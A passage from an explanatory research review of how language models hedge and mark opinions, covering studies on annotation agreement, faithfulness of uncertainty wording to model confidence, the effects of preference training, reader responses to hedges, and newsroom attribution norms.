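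Twenty-four language students trained for a semester and labelled the sentences of 22 TED talks, two students per talk. They first decided whether a sentence was evaluative. If it was, they labelled it as affect (an emotion), judgement (of a person's character or behaviour) or appreciation (of a thing or event). A senior researcher labelled a sample of 440 sentences, and three language models did the same task. The scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

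| Label | Students only | Students with researcher | Qwen with researcher | Llama with researcher | Mistral with researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the senior researcher about as well as the students did on what was evaluative, and somewhat better on the type of evaluation. But Imamovic and colleagues consider all the scores too low for the labels to be reliable training data.

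Some disagreements came from carelessness or limited English, since none of the annotators was a native speaker and pairs did not discuss their answers. Others came from real ambiguity in the text. One student and the senior researcher read "We have knowledge" as praise, while the other student read it as a fact. One student read "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an appreciation of the century, and the other read it as a judgement. The scheme also counts reports of emotion, such as a sentence about biologists getting furious, that this report's definition of an evaluative statement would sometimes exclude. Annotators might agree more often under a narrower definition.

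Low agreement between readers about which sentences are evaluative makes it hard to measure what share of its opinions a model labels. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, and 12 of them contain an evaluation labelled "in my view". If one reader finds 24 evaluative sentences in the text and another finds 40, the model has labelled 50% of its evaluations by the first reader's count and 30% by the second's. The phrase can be counted exactly, but the share is uncertain because it also depends on the number of evaluative sentences.

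### Chatbots and people in the same task

In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 708 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the chat partner had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and the most persuasive people won a bonus. A second study used DeepSeek v3 with new quiz takers. Both models used fewer hedges per word than people did, and more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely".

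The chat partners already knew the answers to the factual questions, so a "maybe" reflected a choice about how to persuade someone rather than doubt about the answer. The models' instructions also discouraged disclaimers and called for a casual style. The lower rate shows that the models could argue without hedging when told to persuade, but it doesn't show that they hedge less in ordinary answers.

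The word lists may also cause the experiment to understate how much surer the models sounded. Liu and colleagues use "boosters" to mean words of degree, such as "very", "so" and "well", rather than words of certainty such as "clearly". Claude used fewer of these boosters than people did. Neither the booster list nor the maximizer list includes "definitely", which both models use repeatedly in the paper's sample chats.

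*Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) compared argumentative essays by ChatGPT with essays by British university students. ChatGPT used significantly fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers, and its essays were more impersonal. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024), a related study of how writers address their readers, compared 145 essays from each group.

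ChatGPT's essays had fewer hedges and fewer boosters, which fits a move towards the informational end of Biber's scale. A writer who had only become more confident would have replaced hedges with boosters. Training on the preferences in Zhou and colleagues' data would encourage a model to use fewer of both, because the raters preferred plain statements to statements with either kind of marker. But a model could also learn this style from encyclopaedias or from the example answers in supervised tuning.

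The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) brings together 44 comparisons of human and model writing. The words that researchers have found to be rarer in model text include "I", "my" and three words from Hyland's list of hedges, "would", "might" and "could". "Can" is more common. Model text also uses the verb "say" less often and refers more to vague groups such as "researchers" and "others". That could make opinions harder to trace to particular people, though word counts alone can't show whether it does.

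### Hesitancy that attaches to nothing

More recently, *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) found plenty of hesitancy in model text. The study collected 150 argumentative texts that people published before ChatGPT's release, half by experts and half by non-experts. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote another 75 on matching topics.

Bakhshi distinguishes two types of marker. "Genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or a degree of likelihood, as in "the replication failure probably reflects sampling variance". "Performed" markers sound thoughtful without identifying what is uncertain, typically by describing a relationship as "deeply nuanced". The table gives the average number per sentence.

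| Type of marker | Human experts | Human non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Both together | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.356 |

The models used performed markers twice as often as either group of people. These made up 32% of the models' total and 17% of the experts'. If Bakhshi had counted both types of marker together, the models would have looked much like the experts. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their texts, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts.

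A language model labelled the markers, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against those of human coders. Some of the definitions are also debatable. "It depends on how one defines causation" is an example of performed hesitancy, even though it specifies what the answer depends on. On a question of value, such as whether a tram line was worth building, "it depends" may be the most accurate answer. The "genuine" category also includes expressions of certainty, such as "certainly" and "must", as well as hedges.

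The prompt matters too. It asked each model to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human authors did not have this last instruction. Bakhshi suggests that it led to more genuine markers and fewer performed ones, but it could just as easily have increased both, because a model can follow it by adding a sentence about how complex the subject is.

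### Why the findings point both ways

Some of the conflict arises because the studies count different things. The list that Liu and colleagues used does not include phrases such as "deeply nuanced", so the same model text could contain fewer hedges than human text by their count and more performed hesitancy by Bakhshi's.

The comparison also depends on whether hedges are counted per word or per chat. Claude's quiz chats averaged 70 words and people's averaged 14. People hedged about 1.4 times as often per word, but because Claude's chats were nearly five times as long, each contained about 3.5 times as many hedges. A reader could reasonably find Claude more hesitant because of the number of hedges, or more assertive because of the unhedged text around them.

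Genre and prompt can have large effects on style. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) accounts for genre by comparing models with people separately for speech, research papers, how-to guides, fiction and news. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček tested the effect of prompts by having GPT-3.5 Turbo continue the same texts both with a one-line instruction and with the long hidden instructions that ChatGPT used at the time. With the long instructions, its style was closer to that of newer models such as GPT-4o than to its own style with the one-line instruction. Yet only nine of the 44 studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed used more than one prompt.

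Findings also go out of date quickly. Of those 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, whereas Bakhshi tested models from 2025 and later. Word choice can change in that time. In CHI papers, the rate of "delve", another supposed sign of AI writing, rose ninefold between 2022 and 2024 and was back to its old level by 2026.

The most important difference for readers is whether a hedge belongs to a particular claim. Compare two versions of the same passage:

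- "The effects of the tram line are complex. It cut traffic by a tenth and cost €410 million."
- "The tram line cut traffic by perhaps a tenth and cost €410 million."

Both versions have one hedge, but only the second shows which figure to doubt. If the traffic figure came from a reliable survey and the cost was a guess, the second version would be worse than one with no hedge, yet its hedge count would still be one. Counts can show that one group of texts has more hedges than another. To find out whether the hedges are in the right places, researchers have to compare them, claim by claim, with the model's confidence or the facts.

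### Base models and tuned models

Comparing chatbots with people can't show what tuning changed, because a base model may already differ from people. Two studies from 2025 included both base and tuned models and measured their style with Biber's features.

Reinhart and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, gave six models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the base versions of Llama imitated human style better than the tuned ones. Tuned models used present participle clauses, such as "reducing traffic across the city", two to five times as often as people, and nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction", 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier that used 66 features identified which of the seven sources, human or model, had written a text with 66% accuracy,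 compared with about 14% for guessing.

Milička and colleagues applied a similar method to 16 models and a broad sample of British writing. They compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. To allow for normal variation in a person's style, they divided the difference by a measure of how much style varies between the two halves of a human text. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, and an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. Most models wrote in a more informational style, in Biber's sense, than people did.

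That shift is consistent with fewer hedges but doesn't prove there were fewer. The informational score combines more than 20 features, so a text can score as more informational by dropping contractions and questions while keeping every "probably". Neither study's main results measure hedges or opinion markers separately.

The closest result for opinion comes from Czech. Milička and colleagues repeated the test with a Czech version of the analysis, in which one dimension runs from "attitudinal" to "factual" text. Most models moved towards the factual end, which suggests that they wrote in a more factual style than the people whose texts they continued. This could make an evaluation read more like a fact. The researchers had no working base model for Czech, so they couldn't attribute the shift to tuning.

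Even the English comparisons don't isolate preference training. A base model continues a text without any instruction, but tuned models tended to summarise or review it, so Milička and colleagues had to tell them to continue in the same style, write at least 5,000 words and not worry about whether the text was factually correct. The tuned Llama 3.1 sometimes failed at the task and produced texts with almost identical scores regardless of the original, which would have increased its average distance from the human texts. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so any difference could come from tuning or from several years of other changes.

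Supervised tuning may also be a cause, since Ulmer and colleagues found a surplus of boosters in most of the supervised datasets they examined. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of three GPT-3 models remains the closest test of how preference training affects hedges.

Open model families allow a better test. Researchers could give the base, supervised and preference-trained checkpoints of Olmo 3 the same texts to continue, in the same format, and check a sample of the markers by hand. If hedges or phrases like "in my view" became rarer only in the preference-trained checkpoint, preference training would be the likely cause.

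## Whether a model's words match its confidence, and what readers take from them

To tell whether a hedge is warranted, researchers need to compare how certain the wording sounds with how confident the model is in the claim. They can measure each in several ways, which explains some of the disagreement about how well current models hedge.

### Turning a hedge into a number

Researchers can measure how readers interpret a phrase such as "likely" by asking them what probability it conveys. The answers vary widely, which can be hidden by an average such as the roughly 42% for "possible" in the research that Ulmer and colleagues review. The answers also depend on context. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability for a risk of deafness than for an equally common risk of insomnia.

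People can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers usually have a language model score how certain each claim sounds. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring models and prompts on 300 short answers with added hedges. The scores from the best combination correlated with human readings at 0.67. A prompt from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva) reached only 0.21, although its scores had agreed well with human readings in that paper's own check.

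For longer texts, Liu, Yona and colleagues used 800 passages with human ratings from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024). The best judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.68. A single human rater's scores correlated with the group average at about 0.7, so the judge was roughly as reliable as one human rater.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of human ratings. They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, then asked online workers to rate 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100. A small model trained on such ratings predicted the average rating with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 points for GPT-5 when asked directly.

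The ratings in Tao and colleagues' test set overstate how much people agree, because the researchers discarded any rating too far from the average for its confidence level. This left about 12,800 of the original 50,000 ratings. Some workers had been careless, such as those who rated a refusal 100, but the filter also removes honest disagreement. The researchers themselves consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

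Another method uses the model's record rather than readers' interpretations. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 of them are right, the phrase means 75% in that model's usage. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) calls this figure *marker confidence*. If a model's answers containing "perhaps" were right 90% of the time, the word would mislead a new reader, but a regular user could learn what it means, provided the model used it the same way on every subject.

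### Estimating the model's own confidence

The most common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question again, typically 20 times, and calculate the percentage of new answers that agree with the original claim. A judge model compares the answers, so "August 1961" counts as agreeing with "1961". A model that repeats a common misconception all 20 times therefore gets a confidence estimate of 100%.

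Measuring confidence with token probabilities takes less computation because the model doesn't have to answer repeatedly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this method for multiple-choice questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They took the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as its next token and rescaled them to add up to one. If the letters have probabilities of 0.36, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.01, which total 0.60, the model's confidence in A is 0.36/0.60, or 60%. For short written answers, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

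Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, and tuning often makes those probabilities too high. Liu, Yona and colleagues used repeated sampling to measure confidence in their main tests because other measures had matched the models' wording poorly in early trials. Choosing a measure on that basis may have led them to somewhat overstate how well the models' wording matches their confidence.

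### A worked example

Yona and colleagues score an answer by averaging the gap between wording and confidence over its claims:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |certainty of the wording − model's confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "The tram line opened in 2021 and probably cost €410 million." Readers take the opening year as 100% certain and the cost, because of "probably", as 70% certain. The researchers then ask the model for the same information 20 more times.

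| Claim | Certainty of the wording | Agreement in new answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 2021 | 1.00 | 12 of 20, or 0.60 | 0.40 |
| It cost €410 million | 0.70 | 14 of 20, or 0.70 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.20, so the answer scores 0.80. Hedging the year with a word that readers take to mean 60% confidence would raise the score to 1. Unnecessary hedges also lower the score. If all 20 new answers had agreed on the cost, "probably" would have left a gap of 0.30 for that claim.

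The same formula gives misleading results for opinions. If the model calls the line a good investment in all 20 new answers, the unmarked verdict "The line was a good investment" gets a perfect score. Preference training can turn a 60–40 split among raters into nearly unanimous answers from the model, which would make its unmarked opinions look more faithful. Tests of faithful marking therefore can't detect a missing "in my view".

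A simple average over many answers would give a high score to a model that always sounds certain, as long as the questions were easy. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of confidence, average the scores within each band, and then average across the bands. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, because its score on each claim equals its confidence in that claim, and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 averages 0.5.

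This method has its own weakness, because a model's score can rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 either through better-placed hedges or simply through more of them. A model that attached a hedge worth 50% to every claim would score 0.75, since its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average, but its hedges would give no sign of which claims to doubt.

### Early tests of tuned models

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five tuned models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of short factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when repeated sampling showed considerable doubt. Their scores for how well their wording matched their confidence were between 0.52 and 0.57.

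Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised Gemini Ultra's score on questions about obscure people and things from 0.54 to 0.70, but most models improved little or not at all. The models' hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. The models also declined to answer more often, 10% of the time compared with 1%, and the scores excluded those cases.

These tests judged the models' hedges by how people read them. Liu, Zong and colleagues asked whether the models used their hedges consistently, whatever people took them to mean. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several Qwen models, on seven datasets in subjects such as medicine, law and school mathematics. For each model and dataset, they calculated how often answers with each hedge were right, then used those figures to predict accuracy on new questions.

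The predictions worked fairly well within a dataset, with an average calibration error of 0.08. On other datasets, the error rose to 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 from asking the models for a percentage. Answers with a given marker tended to be more accurate on datasets where the model was more accurate overall, so "likely" could accompany mostly right answers on an easy subject and many wrong ones on a hard subject.

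The order of the models' markers, ranked by the accuracy of the answers they accompanied, also varied between datasets. For example, "likely" might accompany more accurate answers than "possibly" in medicine but less accurate ones in law. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the best model reached 0.37. The average was still 0.21 when the researchers included only markers that a model had used at least 100 times, which suggests that chance variation in markers used as few as ten times does not alone explain the inconsistency.

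### Faithfulness at different training stages

Liu, Yona and colleagues extended the earlier test to 16 models and ten datasets. They used an ordinary prompt and four that asked for hedges in different ways. The table gives the average faithfulness score with the ordinary prompt and with the best prompt for each dataset. The last column shows how closely the average certainty of a model's wording followed its average confidence across datasets and prompts.

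| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt | Correlation of wording with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised tuning | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
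| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on checkable answers | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Preference training seems to have made little difference to Tulu 3's faithfulness score. The score does not rise with the ordinary prompt, and with the best prompt it rises at each stage, but only by 0.01 and 0.02. Liu, Yona and colleagues point out the rises with the best prompt and suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow an instruction to hedge.

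The correlations suggest that preference training may weaken the link between how sure a model sounds and how confident it is. After supervised tuning, Tulu 3 sounded surer on the datasets where it was more confident, but this correlation disappeared after DPO and only partly returned. Llama 3.1 shows a larger drop between its base and tuned versions, though that comparison can't separate the effects of supervised tuning and preference training. Qwen2.5 had almost no correlation to begin with. All these correlations use averages for whole datasets, so they can't show whether individual hedges moved to the wrong claims.

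The researchers then told the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty and gave them examples of hedges. On the questions about obscure people and things, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 with a basic instruction to hedge to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy barely changed. With detailed hedging instructions that didn't mention self-awareness, both models still scored 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the gain came from the advice on hedging. A model that hedged every answer to the same moderate degree would also score 0.75, so these results alone don't prove that the models learned where to hedge.

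Methods for bringing a model's confidence closer to its accuracy did not reliably make its wording more faithful to that confidence. One method, Fact-and-Reflection, has a model state relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. It lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on the same questions from 0.57 to 0.21.

### Do hedges separate right answers from wrong ones?

Tao and colleagues used their human ratings to convert models' wording into percentages, then compared those percentages with an answer key. The table shows results on SimpleQA's short factual questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to hedge when unsure. ECE leaves out refusals, but AUROC counts a refusal as zero confidence.

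| Model | ECE, ordinary → told to hedge | AUROC, ordinary → told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 → 0.33 | 0.69 → 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.70 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wording was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and instructing it to hedge hardly helped. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's wording became a useful guide to whether its answers were right. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's wording became a much better guide when the model reasoned before answering.

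Tao and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can produce reliable hedges, whereas Yona and colleagues had found that it mostly could not. The newer models may be better at hedging, but the studies also used different tests. Tao and colleagues compared a model's wording with whether its answers were correct, while Yona and colleagues compared it with how consistent the model's answers were. SimpleQA is also hard enough that an overconfident model could lower its ECE by sounding less certain about everything.

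The AUROC results are stronger evidence, because lowering every answer's certainty by the same amount wouldn't change them. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, so its score of 0.76 with the ordinary prompt may come more from well-chosen refusals than from hedges.

### Do hedges keep their meaning?

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, re-examined whether uncertainty markers have stable meanings, using 13 newer models and 11 datasets. They defined a marker's value, which they call *marker internal confidence*, as the model's average confidence in sentences containing that marker, rather than its accuracy. They estimated confidence by repeated sampling. If a model's confidence averages 80% in sentences with "likely", the value of "likely" is 0.80. They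 also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker. They prompted models to use at most one marker per sentence, and only when unsure.

The researchers used seven measures of stability.

| What the measure shows | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when a marker's value predicts confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The same error on a different dataset | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
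| How much one marker's value varies between datasets | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| How much the markers differ from one another within a dataset | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| How well the ranking of markers carries over to other datasets (1 is perfect) | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of a marker's value with accuracy across datasets | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of a marker's value with faithfulness across datasets | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.11 |

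Both measures of variation are the standard deviation divided by the mean. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers had an average value of 0.90, a variation of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Readers could then infer little from "probably" and "possibly" about which claim the model had less confidence in. GPT-5's markers differ more from one another, but their values change a lot from one dataset to the next.

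Liu and Cohan conclude that the models barely distinguish one marker from another. They say a lack of doubtful answers can't be the cause, because confidence ranged from about 0 to 1 in most tasks. But a few doubtful answers are enough to produce that range. If a model was nearly certain of almost all its other answers, most of its markers would have high values even if it used them sensibly.

Much of the consistency in these rankings comes from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, so they contradict Liu, Zong and colleagues less than they first seem to. Most of the 13 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 between datasets, far above the 2025 study's average of 0.21. But when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, it stayed at 0.78.

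Together, the two studies suggest that tuned models are fairly consistent about whether to hedge but inconsistent about which hedge to use. A reader can reasonably treat a hedged sentence as more doubtful than a plain one from the same model, but the choice between "likely" and "possibly" is a less reliable sign of how confident the model is.

Telling models that they are good at sensing uncertainty raised their faithfulness scores in *MetaFaith*. When Liu and Cohan gave four models this kind of instruction, the variation between markers fell in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The higher scores may therefore have come partly from a general shift in tone, which the scoring method rewards.

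The two studies of stable meanings did not compare models before and after preference training, so they can't show whether it causes the inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in any of these tests, and developers have released stronger ones since.

### What readers do with hedges

Hedges only help if readers respond to them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which a fictional AI agent answered questions about obscure capital cities, and players chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later. When players saw only the opening words of an answer, they relied on confident and plain openings about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

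In a longer version, players played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored zero. Marvin was wrong half the time, so a player who always relied on his answers would finish with zero points. Each version had 25 players, but the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to filter out careless participants.

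| Marvin's wording | Correct decisions in rounds with misplaced wording | Correct decisions in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched whether the answer was right | None of these rounds | 97% |
| Boosters on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on five right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered fully from Marvin's unnecessary hedges but not from confident errors. After a few of these errors early on, they made more mistakes even when Marvin's wording was reliable again. They also began to rely on hedged answers more often, although every hedged answer in that version was wrong.

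The game exaggerates the effect that hedges usually have. Players couldn't judge the answers for themselves, and in the version with reliable wording, a hedge always meant that Marvin was wrong. Chatbot users rarely have such a clear signal or get feedback after every answer. Without that feedback, they may never discover the errors, which could make overconfidence more harmful in practice.

Hedges can help even when a system places them at random. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could also follow links or use any other source. In two of the groups, half of the answers expressed doubt, and the researchers chose which ones without regard to whether they were right.

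First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", made participants less confident in the engine and less likely to agree with it. These participants also gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong ones, according to Kim and colleagues. Since the hedges were unrelated to which answers were wrong, they must have worked by making people more careful. Half the answers were wrong, so more care was likely to help. The same random hedges could do harm in a system that is right 95% of the time.

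Impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Tuned models often write in an impersonal style. If training removes "I'm not sure" and leaves "there is some uncertainty", the remaining hedges may influence readers less.

### The gap between models and their readers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' confidence, as measured by their token probabilities.

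| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

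The researchers then varied whether an answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's estimates followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so preference training could make readers more trusting even without adding boosters.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-matched wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to suit the model's confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the simulation used existing responses, it can't show how people would adapt to a model that always worded its answers this way.

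Participants made better estimates when the wording matched the model's confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could consult other sources and did improve. Readers who learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong still need some way to find the right one.

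### Would more hedging make answers useless?

A chatbot that hedged everything would be tiresome and uninformative. In Zhou and colleagues' game, unnecessary hedges hurt players, who did worst in the rounds where Marvin hedged right answers. But the harm depends on where a chatbot hedges and how much an error matters.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A reader looks up every hedged answer and relies on the rest. As in the game, the reader earns one point for relying on a right answer and zero for looking something up. The last two columns compare a one-point penalty for relying on a wrong answer with a three-point penalty.

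| Which answers have a hedge | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 chosen at random | 60 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| 10 right and 15 wrong | 70 | 5 | 65 | 55 |

Well-placed hedges help slightly when errors do little harm and a great deal when errors do serious harm, even though ten of the 25 hedges are on correct answers. Hedging every answer is the worst policy in both settings, and hedging at random is worse than not hedging at all.

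As with Kalai and colleagues' penalties, relying on an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when an error loses one point, or more than 75% likely when an error loses three. An answer that is 60% likely to be right therefore needs no warning in a pub quiz but needs one when the question is about medicine doses. No single rate of hedging suits both, and Zhou and colleagues recommend adjusting the rate to the context.

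Whether more hedging would help readers also depends on the model. When Tao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge, its wording became a good guide to which answers were right. With the same instruction, GPT-5's wording remained close to chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

People also seem to value hedges that match a model's confidence. In *MetaFaith*, human judges preferred answers produced with more detailed hedging instructions over answers produced with a basic instruction to hedge 83% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found a slight dislike of hedges in the preference data they analysed, but the two results are compatible because the *MetaFaith* judges compared answers produced with two different hedging instructions, not hedged answers with plain ones.

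## The newsroom line between fact and opinion, and how AI assistants keep it

Journalists have rules for when a value judgment must be attributed to someone. Tests of hedging can't show whether a judgment needs that attribution. In 2025, a group of public broadcasters used these rules to assess thousands of answers from AI assistants.

### The working rules

News organisations word their rules differently but agree on the main points. Reporters attribute a judgement to the person or organisation that made it. Reuters tells its journalists to keep their own opinions out of news stories. The New York Times runs its opinion section separately from its newsroom and labels some of its reporters' interpretive pieces "News Analysis". Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, audiences should not be able to tell what its journalists personally think about controversial public matters, but the journalists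 may give professional judgements based on evidence.

A reporter could handle the verdict on the tram line in several ways. The figures here are invented.

| Version | Sentence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked evaluation | "The tram line was a good investment." | Nothing, until the reader picks a standard |
| Attributed opinion | "The city's transport director called the tram line a good investment." | Whether the director said so |
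| Checkable fact | "The tram line carried 9 million passengers in its first year, 2 million more than the city had forecast." | The passenger count and the forecast |

Attribution turns a claim about the line into a claim about the director. It adds no support for the verdict, but it tells readers whose verdict it is, so they can allow for the director's interest in the project. The version with passenger numbers replaces the verdict with one reason to think the line was worth building, and leaves readers to judge whether it was.

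A professional judgement is an inference the reporter draws from the figures, such as "With passenger numbers this far above forecast, the line will probably repay its cost earlier than planned." The line's later accounts could prove that prediction wrong. A reporter who wrote "The city was right to build it" would be making an evaluation instead.

### Is there a line to keep?

An old objection to these rules is that facts and opinions don't divide cleanly. Choosing which facts to report requires judging what matters, and many ordinary words describe and evaluate at once. One question the broadcasters asked the assistants was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Evidence about Hungarian elections and courts bears on the answer, but "dictator" is also a condemnation, and people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether to call him one.

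The usual reply is that the rule concerns attribution. An editor can ask who is making a claim, and whether the reader can tell, without having a theory of facts and values. "Orbán's critics call him a dictator" is accurate however "dictator" is defined.

Attribution works well for verdicts but less well for established facts, because it can make a settled finding sound disputed, as in "Some scientists say the climate is warming." Editors can't attribute everything, so they still have the difficult task of deciding which claims are disputed enough to need a named source. This distinction is easier to apply than one between facts and values, but it can differ from one country or year to the next.

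### Can readers supply a missing label?

Unmarked evaluations can mislead readers who don't recognise them as opinions. In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), Pew Research Center asked 5,035 US adults to classify five factual statements, five opinion statements and two borderline ones. Participants had to call a statement factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not they thought it was true. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% did so for all five opinions. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. Most participants got at least three right in each set, but guessing would achieve that for a given set half the time.

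In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) asked participants to classify 12 statements about current affairs as fact or opinion, and nearly half did no better than chance. Many of the mistakes followed party lines. The more polarised people's feelings about the parties were, the more they treated their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. If a chatbot doesn't mark an evaluation as opinion, the readers who already agree with it are therefore the most likely to take it as fact.

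Both studies used bare statements, so they don't show whether adding "critics argue" would help. Most experiments on labels concern whole articles. The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin found that labels such as "opinion" or "analysis" did not by themselves raise readers' trust in a story, and many participants never noticed them. Readers can easily skip a label above a headline, but an attribution such as "the director called it" is part of the sentence. Showing people the same chatbot answer with and without such wording would be a more direct test.

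### How the broadcasters tested the assistants

The largest body of evidence on how assistants distinguish fact from opinion is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The BBC led the audit, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, coordinated it. It involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

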